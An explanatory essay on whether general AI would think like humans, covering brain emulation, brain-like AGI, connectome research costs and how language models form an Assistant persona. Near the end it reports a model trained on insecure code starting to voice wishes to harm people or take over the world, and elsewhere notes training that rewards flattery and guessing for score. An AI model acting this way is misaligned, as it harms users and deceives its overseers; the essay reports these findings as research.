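# Whether general AI would copy human thinking or develop intelligence that people cannot follow

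## What it means for an AI to think like a human

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do. People have long disagreed about whether such a system would think as they do. Some expect the first AGI to think like a human because its makers will copy the brain or have the machine learn from people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects them to copy the brain. He gave 2029 as his date for a functioning artificial brain in a *Fortune* interview with O'Keefe (2013), *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* Others expect AGI to work in ways foreign to us, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in September 2026.

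The two camps overlap more than this suggests. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) credits Kurzweil with foreseeing that machines would begin to overtake people at about this point in the history of computing, but he rejects the assumption that such machines resemble us. So part of the disagreement is about what it would mean for a machine to resemble us.

### Four kinds of likeness

An AI could resemble a person in its origin, internal computations, behaviour or motives. People who argue about "human-like AI" often establish one kind of similarity and then argue as if they had established another.

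An AI could resemble a human in its origin, internal computation, behaviour or motives. Origin is the process that made the system. Natural selection and a childhood among other people shape a human brain, and no computer program has that history. Internal computation is whatever happens between input and output. A program with no evolutionary past might still use the same method as a brain, especially if a problem has only one good method. Behaviour is what an observer sees. Motives are the outcomes that a system's actions aim at, and they may have little to do with its ability. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

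The easiest mistake is to infer from a chatbot's human-like conversation that it is human-like in other ways. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats such dialogue as insufficient grounds for attributing human-like experience, and adds that an artificial mind, if one is possible at all, need not be organised like ours. In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002), the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman had already pointed out that the processing inside a system can be far richer than its visible behaviour, because its channels of expression are narrow and most of its internal processes have no direct connection to the outside. Two systems could therefore produce the same conversation through quite different internal processes.

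Pachocki writes that because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, we cannot assume that it adheres to human principles by default. That seems right, but although the different origin removes one reason to expect human motives, it is not a reason to expect inhuman ones.

The word "alien" also has several meanings. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) found that writers use it for systems with an unfamiliar origin and profile of abilities, systems with goals that diverge from ours, and systems that produce ideas people were unlikely to think of. We could fully understand a system that was alien in all three ways. The paper focuses on a stronger sense, in which a system uses concepts no human has.

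An AI can be good at a task without thinking like a human. A pocket calculator is better at long division than any person, but it uses electronic circuits rather than remembered times tables. Chess is a more instructive example because, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky recall, people considered it the epitome of intelligence until the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions, whereas a grandmaster considers a few promising ones.

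In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) describes running DQN, a DeepMind program that learns Atari video games from scratch, in his laboratory at Imperial College London. For hours the gunship in *Space Invaders* flickered about uselessly. The program eventually became very good, and in many games it reached or passed human level, but Shanahan saw no sign that it used objects, movements and rules as a human player does. His impression came from watching the screen rather than measuring the network, but the hours of useless play are hard to reconcile with a human way of learning.

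*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes *human-like* intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from *human-level* intelligence, which achieves comparable results. Neither implies the other. For example, a program modelled faithfully on human memory and attention might be mediocre at everything. The paper objects to the prevailing definitions of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, because a definition based on performance doesn't help engineers decide what to build. That may be so, but such a definition leaves open whether AGI would think like a human. If AGI had to use human-like processes to qualify, the definition would settle that question without any evidence about how the machines work.

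### The space of possible minds

Sloman also supplied the image that many people in this debate use, the space of possible minds. It comes from his 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, which the science writer Philip Ball quotes at length in *The Book of Minds* (2022). In the passages Ball reprints, Sloman wrote that there is clearly not just one sort of mind: infants differ from adults, chimpanzees from mice, and two identical computers from each other if they run different programs. He described a space with many discontinuities and "not two but many extremes", with thermostats somewhere near one of them. He wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. Instead, they would list what each kind of system can and cannot do, then explain which mechanisms give it those abilities.

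In his 2002 paper, Sloman adds that different architectures need different vocabularies, so awareness in a flea is very different from awareness in the chimpanzee it bites. If he is right, the question "does it think like a human?" has no yes-or-no answer, and answering it takes a long list of comparisons.

*The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a map of possible minds in which all humans fit into one tiny dot. The dot lies within a wider region of smarter minds that we would still recognise as people, and that region lies within a much larger volume that contains most possible AIs. Two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia. Yudkowsky then considers every mind whose design fits into a trillion bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion such minds. A claim that all minds do X therefore has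 that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind does X has as many chances to be true. He advises against generalising over all minds, and above all against predicting an AI by imagining oneself in its place.

Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many possible minds. If a mind has a favourite number N, we can copy it, change the number to N+1, and repeat this forever. The proof works if one differing fact is enough to make a new mind, but the resulting minds are nearly identical, so we learn little from counting them.

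The map of possible minds doesn't show how likely engineers are to reach each region. Engineers start from what they know how to build, keep what works and sells, and have recently begun training systems on text that people wrote. Any of these habits could make a small region near the human dot far more probable than the huge remainder. Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that an AI *must* be like us, but it doesn't show that the AIs people actually build will be unlike us. The map also has no agreed measure of distance, so a system might be very close to us in behaviour but far from us in its computations.

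The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) considers what pushes a design toward one kind of mind or another, which helps in judging how likely AI is to think like a human. In *The space of minds*, he describes animal intelligence as a single point or small cloud among possible minds, put there by the pressure to survive. Animals have bodies to keep alive, drives for status and reproduction, and other animals to befriend or outwit. They also need all-round competence, because failing at almost any task can mean death. Different pressures shape large language models (programs that learn to produce text from the statistics of existing text). They first learn to imitate human writing. Developers then train them to score well on sets of problems, which encourages guessing at what earns the score, and select them by the votes of ordinary users, which encourages flattery. A model's abilities can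 stay uneven because it doesn't die when it fails a task, such as counting the letters in "strawberry".

Karpathy calls these models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, and immediately qualifies this because they are still shaped by the human artefacts they learn from. His post is short and has no measurements, but it replaces the question of how large the space of possible minds is with a question about causes, which researchers can investigate.

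### Routes to AGI

How human an AGI turns out to be depends partly on how people build it. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes three main routes:

- **Whole brain emulation.** Researchers scan one particular person's brain in detail, translate the scan into a model and run the model on a computer. The result should resemble the person they scanned.
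- **Brain-like AGI**, which Eth calls neuromorphic. Researchers study the brain, borrow key features of its architecture and build something new with them, without copying anybody.
- **Engineering from scratch**, or *de novo* AGI. Programmers conceive of algorithms that yield intelligence, with no obligation to the brain at all.

The line between emulation and brain-like design is blurry. A simulation of a generic human brain, rather than a specific person's, would fall somewhere between the two. The routes also require different knowledge. Emulating a brain requires an enormous amount of detail about it but could get by with less theory, while designing brain-like AGI requires understanding the principles.

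A faithful emulation of a person would share that person's computations, behaviour and motives, and would even copy the products of a human history. Brain-like AGI might compute much as we do but lack our motives because, as Eth notes in summarising Bostrom, compassion and other human values would not automatically come with the architecture. AGI engineered from scratch could resemble us in any of these ways, but nothing about that approach guarantees it.

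In 2017, Eth expected the from-scratch route either to extend the machine learning of that time or to produce an abstract system that maximises a numerical goal. Today's leading systems fit his scheme badly, and the way developers make them helps explain why.

### How developers make a current model

Developers start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units, called neurons because brains loosely inspired them, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that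 pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Most of the text that language models train on comes from people, but not all of it. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* (July 2026) lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models among the model's training data.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document but does not yet work well as an assistant. Developers may then train it further on chosen examples, and they use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences between answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so nobody needs to show the model how to reach it. The model produces attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to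 the successful ones.

Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's year-end review, which describes this automatically checked training as a major new stage in building a model. Models trained this way spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning to humans, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps and going back over them. The text a model writes while working toward its answer is called its chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues compare a model that answers at once with a reasoning model, using a riddle about something dark in the morning light, which lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The first model chose a sugar cube and defended the choice in a cheerful tone. The reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean.

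No one scanned a brain to make such a system, and its units only loosely resemble real neurons. "From scratch" is not a good description either, because programmers wrote the training procedure but not the model's methods for solving problems, and the model was trained on a vast record of human thinking. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Pretraining makes the model more like humans, at least in its behaviour. Reinforcement learning for results favours whatever method scores well, whether or not it is human-like. Knowing how the model was trained is not enough to tell which influence is stronger in its computations or its motives.

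### Three kinds of incomprehension

People who call a future AI incomprehensible may mean that nobody could predict its actions, that nobody could understand its internal workings, or that it would have ideas nobody could learn. A system can pose one of these problems without the others.

The programmers who write a chess program may understand every line of its code, but to predict each of its moves they would have to play as well as it does. This is the intuition behind what writers on AI call Vinge's principle. Pachocki worries about a different source of unpredictability, which is that more capable systems face situations increasingly unlike their training, where it becomes hard to be sure how they will act.

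Anyone can predict that a network trained to recognise handwritten digits will label a clear 7 as a 7, but its workings are a mass of numbers. Large models have this problem on a far greater scale. Developers can inspect every weight, yet Bengio and colleagues still describe the models' inner workings as poorly understood. Pachocki compares studying them to neuroscience, in which researchers find small mechanisms here and there but have no description of the whole that we can fully understand. Reading a model's chain of thought helps, but only with the reasoning written there. He reports that newer models have become much smarter even without a chain of thought, and reasoning that stays inside the network leaves no text to read.

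Pierucci and colleagues add that finding something inside a network is different from knowing what it means. Researchers might locate a representation (a pattern of activity that stands for something and affects what the network does), measure when it is active, and change the network's behaviour by altering it, yet still not know what it stands for. Their methods might be temporarily inadequate, or the representation might stand for a concept that people cannot adequately form, which would be the last and most radical kind of incomprehension.

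Ideas that people don't happen to have are much less of a problem than ideas they can't understand. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, but English speakers can see the difference once somebody points it out. A surprising scientific hypothesis from an AI would be similar if scientists could follow it after hearing it. Pierucci and colleagues argue that there are more possible distinctions inside a model than finite human descriptions can pick out, but they leave it as an empirical question whether trained models use any of the extra ones.

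Yampolskiy thinks logic alone shows that a human mind could never fully understand some possible minds, because it has a finite number of possible states, too few to match each of theirs with a separate one. But understanding a thing usually means having a compact account of how it works, not a separate mental state for each of its states. A large enough bank of blank computer memory also has more possible states than a brain, yet nobody finds it mysterious. To show that an AI's ideas were beyond us, one would have to show that no such account exists, or that none would fit in a human head.

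## Copying a human brain, or only its design

Whole brain emulation is the most literal way to make a machine that thinks like a person, but nobody has yet emulated even a fly's brain. An emulation would keep far more of what makes a mind human than brain-like AGI, which borrows only the brain's design.

### What counts as a copy

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating one. If a brain in state x(t) receives input I at time t, a rule f gives its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another rule g gives its output behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A program simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its states also change according to f, though they may be labelled differently.

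This standard is probably impossible to meet strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that a tiny difference at the start grows until two runs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would still come to behave differently from the original person, but only in ways that the person might have behaved anyway.

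*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or say that it didn't. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

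### Copying without understanding

Emulation appeals mainly because it might not require a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that engineers need only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment. The engineers could succeed without knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, or how all the parts together produce thought. In 2008 this made emulation look like a more predictable project than AI. Its goal was well defined and researchers could extrapolate existing technology towards it, while nobody in AI could measure how far they still had to go.

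In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson gave Horgan a comparison from software. Someone who wants to keep using a program from an old computer can watch what it does, guess how it works and write a new version. Or they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer look like the old one to the program. They don't have to understand the program at all to write the emulator.

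Programmers who write an emulator for an old computer don't have to understand the software it ran, but they do have to understand the computer. Engineers designed its processor and wrote down what every instruction does. Nobody has such a manual for neurons, so a brain emulation project would have to discover their local rules by experiment. The project could do without a theory of the whole brain, but it would need a very good theory of the brain's parts.

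Kurzweil relied more on understanding the brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that better scans would let engineers work out what each region does and build the equivalent. He thought the design had to be manageable because the human genome, which specifies it, compresses to tens of millions of bytes. This argument is reasonable for the brain a baby starts with, but an adult's memories and habits are not in the genome, so copying a particular person would still require a scan of that person's brain.

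### From living tissue to a running model

Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers have to record its activity beforehand. They can insert electrodes, which detect individual electrical spikes but only in relatively few cells, or they can engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. Filming records many more neurons but is usually too slow to detect every spike.

To make a connectome, a map of a brain's wiring, researchers chemically fix an animal's brain after its death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer until the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two together, and people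 have to find and correct these errors. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is bigger and has many more branches.

Next, researchers infer how each neuron and each synapse (a connection between neurons) behaves. They write equations for the neurons and adjust the numbers in them until the model's activity resembles the recordings. Finally, they run the model and compare its activity with recordings they didn't use for the fitting. They can also connect the model to a simulated body and see whether it behaves like the animal.

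The wiring map, or connectome, constrains those equations but does not fully determine them. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong or fast each synapse is, or the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. Electron microscopes also capture very little of the chemistry, so two synapses that look alike may have different receptors and respond differently to the same signal.

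The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a later experiment in which researchers activated neurons with light and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with.

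Learning is even harder to copy, because synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear over minutes to weeks, and a scan records them at a single moment. A model that leaves out these changes might react like the original for a while, but it could not form lasting memories. High-resolution scanning kills the tissue, so nobody can scan a brain, let it learn for a week and scan it again.

### Where the work stands, from worm to human

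Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. No one has recorded the activity of that many neurons at once in any animal. The best recordings of the worm cover about half its neurons, because its head swings and its body twists as it crawls. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has simulated a worm that can crawl but cannot learn or follow a scent. A newer model, BAAIWorm, links a simulated nervous system and body and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement.

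Young zebrafish are easier to film because they are transparent. Recordings cover about 80% of the brain, but they sample activity much more slowly than neurons spike. Schons describes a project that recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish during behavioural tasks, then scanned the same fish's brain. Modellers can therefore check the fish's wiring against its activity, instead of combining a map from one animal with recordings from another.

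Researchers have densely reconstructed a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but have proofread only a small fraction of it. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully proofread 104 of its about 16,000 neurons.

In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120th of natural speed. But the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head, which is far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. The simulation shows that computers can handle a network of roughly the right size, but it isn't a copy of anybody's brain.

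### The fruit fly simulation

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a wiring map can produce realistic behaviour. It models about 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly, using the number of synapses between each pair and a prediction of whether each neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

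The simulated neurons are simple. Each has a voltage v, which changes at the rate (g − (v − v₀))/T, where v₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is a time constant, and g is the input from other neurons. When an upstream neuron fires, g jumps in proportion to the number of synapses between the two cells, then fades within milliseconds. A neuron whose voltage reaches −45 millivolts fires and resets. Every neuron has the same settings, and the team tuned only one number, the strength assigned to each synapse.

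When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed. This happened in every run with the real wiring but in one run out of 100 after they shuffled the connection strengths at random, so the result depends on the details of that wiring.

They then tested the model against living flies. For each of 106 types of neuron, they predicted whether activating that type alone would make the fly extend its proboscis, then used light to activate it in real flies. The model predicted extension for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. Of the 95 types it ruled out, four produced some movement. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 are more impressive than the overall accuracy of 95%, because so few types cause movement that predicting "no movement" every time would have been 87% accurate.

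Researchers had associated one little-understood class of taste neurons with attraction to low salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. Of the model's 164 testable predictions, 91% agreed with experiments. Excluding the screen of 106 types, the figure was 84%.

The model by Shiu and colleagues leaves out a great deal. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting one that has no other input does nothing, and the model got some inhibitory cells wrong for this reason. It has no direct electrical junctions between cells, no long-range chemical signals, and no hunger or other internal state, and it doesn't learn. It also covers short paths from sensation to action, such as tasting sugar and extending the proboscis, where wiring should matter most. Mineault notes that wiring drives function in the highly stereotyped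 brain of a fly, while learning drives much of it in the mammalian cortex. Success with flies is therefore weaker evidence about human brains than the difference in neuron numbers alone might suggest.

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a fly brain model to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model was based on Shiu's, and the company had not released the link to the body, which was the new part. In June, a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published the first connected map of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that local circuits near the moving parts, not one command centre in the brain, control many behaviours. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve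 cord followed in September. It has 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

The male map set off a craze for videos in which "fly brains" played *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault examined the demonstrations' code where it had been published and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The *Beat Saber* program had overfitted to one song, made little use of its visual input and failed on other songs. Some projects trained a flexible controller on top of the wiring, which can learn the game regardless of what the wiring contributes. A full loop from the senses through an unaltered connectome to movement is still a research problem.

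### What a human map would cost

In 2023, the charity Wellcome studied what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* gives a goal of 10 to 15 years and estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. According to Schons, the study put the cost for the mouse's 70 million neurons at $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading.

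The proofreading bill for 70 million neurons works out to $100 to $300 per neuron. At that price, proofreading the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost between $8.6 trillion and $26 trillion. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) uses a threshold of $100 billion for a human map, which allows only about $1.16 per neuron for everything. To meet that threshold, the cost per neuron would have to fall by a factor of roughly 90 to 260.

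Proofreading may well get that cheap. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program from Google, cuts human proofreading about eightyfold, which would bring Wellcome's figure down to between $1.25 and $3.75. Imaging would then be the obstacle. Wellcome's imaging budget works out at $3 to $4 per mouse neuron, about three times the human allowance. The human brain also has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain but only 1,200 times as many neurons, so there is more tissue to image per neuron.

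These estimates are rough. Schons elsewhere puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which would mean $70 billion for a mouse, several times Wellcome's total. But the cost per neuron has fallen steeply over the long run, from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. Schons thinks expansion microscopy, better tracing software and protein labels that give each neuron its own colour could together produce a mouse map in about five years for $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron.

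A map is only one part of an emulation. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect emulations of the fruit fly and zebrafish in three to eight years and of a human in a few decades. In Schons's optimistic forecast, a convincing mouse emulation arrives in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. For the human emulation, he allows for ten times the cost and a further 20 to 50 years. He estimates that a first human map would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, so the forecast depends on equipment getting much cheaper.

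He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers would combine data from many brains to fill the gaps in each. It would have a human kind of mind but would not be a copy of any one person.

### Would emulations come first?

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed account of a world in which emulations, which Hanson calls ems, arrive before any other human-level AI. Because nobody has to understand a brain to copy it, companies scan a few very capable people, train the copies for particular jobs and duplicate them as often as they like. Ems take over most jobs, and the economy doubles every few weeks. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrive, judging by their rate of progress when he wrote the book.

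Experts disagreed about the promise of copying the brain even before the recent boom in AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of 2014 notes on a book by Bostrom, describes a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose several. None of the 100 most-cited AI authors surveyed chose whole brain emulation, while 46% of the surveyed attendees of AGI conferences did. Because the question was about contribution, the answers don't show how many in either group expected an emulation to come first.

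The most-cited researchers look right so far. AI systems built without brain scans already do much skilled intellectual work, while emulation researchers are still trying to get an emulated fly to walk. Limited funding explains part of this gap. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A sudden shift of funding could speed up the research, but soaking, expanding and imaging brain tissue would still take time, and Schons doubts that AI can speed up a long series of physical steps as much as it speeds up programming.

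By 2026 there was also an argument that brain emulations, even if they arrived, would not compete with purpose-built AI. Schons estimates that emulating a human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 20,000 graphics processors. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, perhaps 200 times what an expensive human expert charges. If one copy of a large language model needs ten such processors, the same hardware could run 2,000 copies.

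Cheaper chips wouldn't close this gap, because they make both kinds of system cheaper. Emulation would have a better chance if most biological detail turned out not to matter for thought, because engineers could then leave it out. But a faithful copy would still have to reproduce the inefficiencies of a brain that evolved to fit inside a skull and run a body, while an AI designer can leave them out. Emulations might still be worth their price for jobs that need a particular person's judgement or values, but they look uncompetitive as a source of general intellectual labour.

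Researchers who copied a brain would probably still have to work out the rules by which the cortex learns, so that the emulation could learn properly. Anyone who had those rules could put them into a new machine without first scanning a brain.

### Brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, considers this possibility in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume, starts with no useful knowledge and acquires it from experience. Genes largely specify the steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It supplies the innate drives, including hunger, pain, curiosity, and the roots of friendship, envy and pride.

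When a child thinks about getting a biscuit, the learning subsystem produces the thought, and other learned circuits predict what would follow, such as a sweet taste. The steering subsystem contains no concept of a biscuit. It receives the prediction of sweetness, combines it with the child's hunger level, and sends back a signal that makes the thought more or less attractive. If the child acts on the thought, the actual taste corrects the prediction. After years of this, the child has wants that genes do not specify, such as wanting to visit an aunt who bakes.

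An engineer who builds an AGI on this plan needs a powerful learning subsystem, which is the source of its ability. Some human drives, like curiosity, probably also help a system become competent, but Byrnes sees no reason why compassion or the wish for approval would be necessary. He points out that some highly intelligent people have very little compassion. Those social drives also depend on small, intricate brain circuits that neuroscientists understand poorly, and a company could leave these drives out and reward the system for profits or correct answers instead. The resulting AGI would learn much as a human does, but with goals that no human has ever had.

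Byrnes argues that upbringing works on children because they have drives that make them care what others think of them. A machine without those drives might grow up among people and learn all about human morality, yet treat it as a fact to plan around, like the weather.

Byrnes's account of the drives depends on a disputed claim that nearly all of the cortex learns from scratch. Cortical areas have a fairly consistent layout from person to person, and some neuroscientists think the genes specify more of their content than he allows. If they are right, engineers who copied the cortex closely might also copy some human tendencies. But the engineers would still have to choose the rewards, and the learning method would not require them to choose human ones.

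### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton gave a reason to doubt that AGI would even learn as humans do. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he described a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge of how people think into a program, which helps at first. Then progress stalls, and a more general method that can use more computing power overtakes the program.

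Sutton's examples include chess, where massive search beat methods based on human understanding of the game, and Go, where search combined with learning from self-play did the same 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that encoded knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers stopped designing detectors for edges and shapes and let neural networks learn their own. He concluded that search and learning are the methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper, and that designers should stop trying to build in the contents of human minds.

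Sutton's argument counts heavily against emulation, which copies billions of details from one brain whether they help or not, but less against Byrnes's proposal. A brain-like AGI would copy the brain's learning method and acquire its knowledge from experience, which is close to what Sutton recommends. That learning method might even be one of the general methods Sutton praises, since the neural networks that outperformed other methods in computer vision began as a loose imitation of the brain.

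The lesson also generalises from a handful of fields, chosen by someone who already knew how each had turned out, so it doesn't rule out the next advance coming from neuroscience. But it describes the incentives well. A laboratory that can improve its system by buying more chips has little reason to wait for neuroscientists to explain the hypothalamus. If an idea from the brain does help, engineers will change it as soon as a less brain-like version scores better.

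### How long an emulation would stay human

Even a good emulation of a person would start out only as human as the copy was accurate. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that a poor copy might do some human tasks while being alien in other ways. Errors in the learning rules would be especially hard to catch, because a copy could pass every test on its first day and then form memories, moods and habits slightly wrongly for years. Even small errors might matter, since drugs that alter brain chemistry only slightly can noticeably change someone's personality.

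Hanson describes ems that run at 1,000 times human speed, which he calls kilo-ems. A kilo-em experiences a thousand years in one calendar year, far more than any human mind has ever had to absorb. Hanson thinks minds become inflexible as they adapt to their circumstances, so an em would stop being competitive with younger ones after a few subjective centuries, and a kilo-em would live through 300 years in less than four months.

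Each copy of a human brain would still have a recognisably human mind, but a society of copies would select heavily for a few kinds of people and give them very odd lives. In Hanson's scenario, most wages go to copies, or "ems", of the 1,000 most productive people, who tend to be smart, conscientious and married, and who work perhaps 12 hours a day. Many ems exist only for a short task and regard ending as something like forgetting an afternoon. Hanson says that ems would reject many values we hold dear, but would be no stranger to us than we would be to our ancestors.

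Deliberate editing could take emulations much further from human thinking. Hanson assumes that they allow only a limited set of useful tweaks, because brains are too complicated and too poorly understood to reorganise. That may be true of the first emulations, but having them would weaken the assumption. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that emulations would be an ideal test bed for neuroscience. Experimenters could copy a mind, change one thing, run the copy at high speed, compare it with the original and keep whatever worked better, without understanding why it worked. If they selected edits for productivity, the procedure would not protect human traits that don't contribute to it. An emulation might stay human for centuries of its own time if left alone, but it could lose much of its likeness to us far sooner if competing firms kept improving it. Because emulations could run faster than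 brains, even less time would pass by our calendar.

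## How human a model trained on human text becomes

Human text is much easier to collect than brain scans, but it gives a much less complete picture of people. Models trained on it can predict many of the choices people make in psychology experiments, yet they sometimes reach their answers by methods unlike any taught in school.

### Why predicting text means modelling people

Pretraining lowers the average penalty a network receives when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The network gives a probability to every token that might come next, and if it gave probability p to the one that actually did, the penalty is −log p. This is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

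Learning spelling and grammar lowers a network's prediction error a lot. To lower it further, the network has to pick up on whatever else determined the text, and much of that was what people were thinking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example of a story continued by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been after the same job for months, and the model has David give her a lukewarm reference. This continuation is likely only because of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Predicting a speech by Barack Obama, or the next reply in a forum argument, also takes some model of the person speaking.

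But two networks that give every token the same probability get the same penalty, whatever happens inside them. Training on a worked solution to 347 × 28 rewards a network for having some way of arriving at 9,716, which doesn't have to be the method children learn at school.

A predictor's task is also different from a writer's. The author of a detective story knows who did it, but a network has to infer that from the clues and then predict how this particular author would word the confession. It also has to predict the words of every other kind of writer, from chemists to teenagers on gaming forums, which no human has ever needed to do. So there is good reason to expect a model trained this way to learn a great deal about human thinking, but much less reason to expect it to do its own work the way people do.

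### A character, or something playing one

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call their account of chatbots the persona selection model. In pretraining, the network learns to simulate a huge cast of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people, and real and fictional AIs. Later training selects and refines one of these, the helpful Assistant. A user talking to Claude is mostly dealing with this character, and can predict its behavior by asking what such a character would do. The network differs from the character it produces, rather as a novelist differs from the people in the novel. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers.

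The account does best at explaining some odd results of narrow training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, though the code mentioned neither. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious, so if training makes the Assistant more like whoever would write such code, it should become more malicious too. The effect should then disappear when users in the training examples openly ask for insecure code, because complying is no longer a sign of bad character, and it does disappear. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

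Evidence also comes from inside the networks. Researchers found a pattern of activity that drove the bad behaviour in a version of GPT-4o that had turned malicious in this way. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Another team found a direction in models' internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. They also found it in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional humans. Models' human origins sometimes show in what they write, too. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

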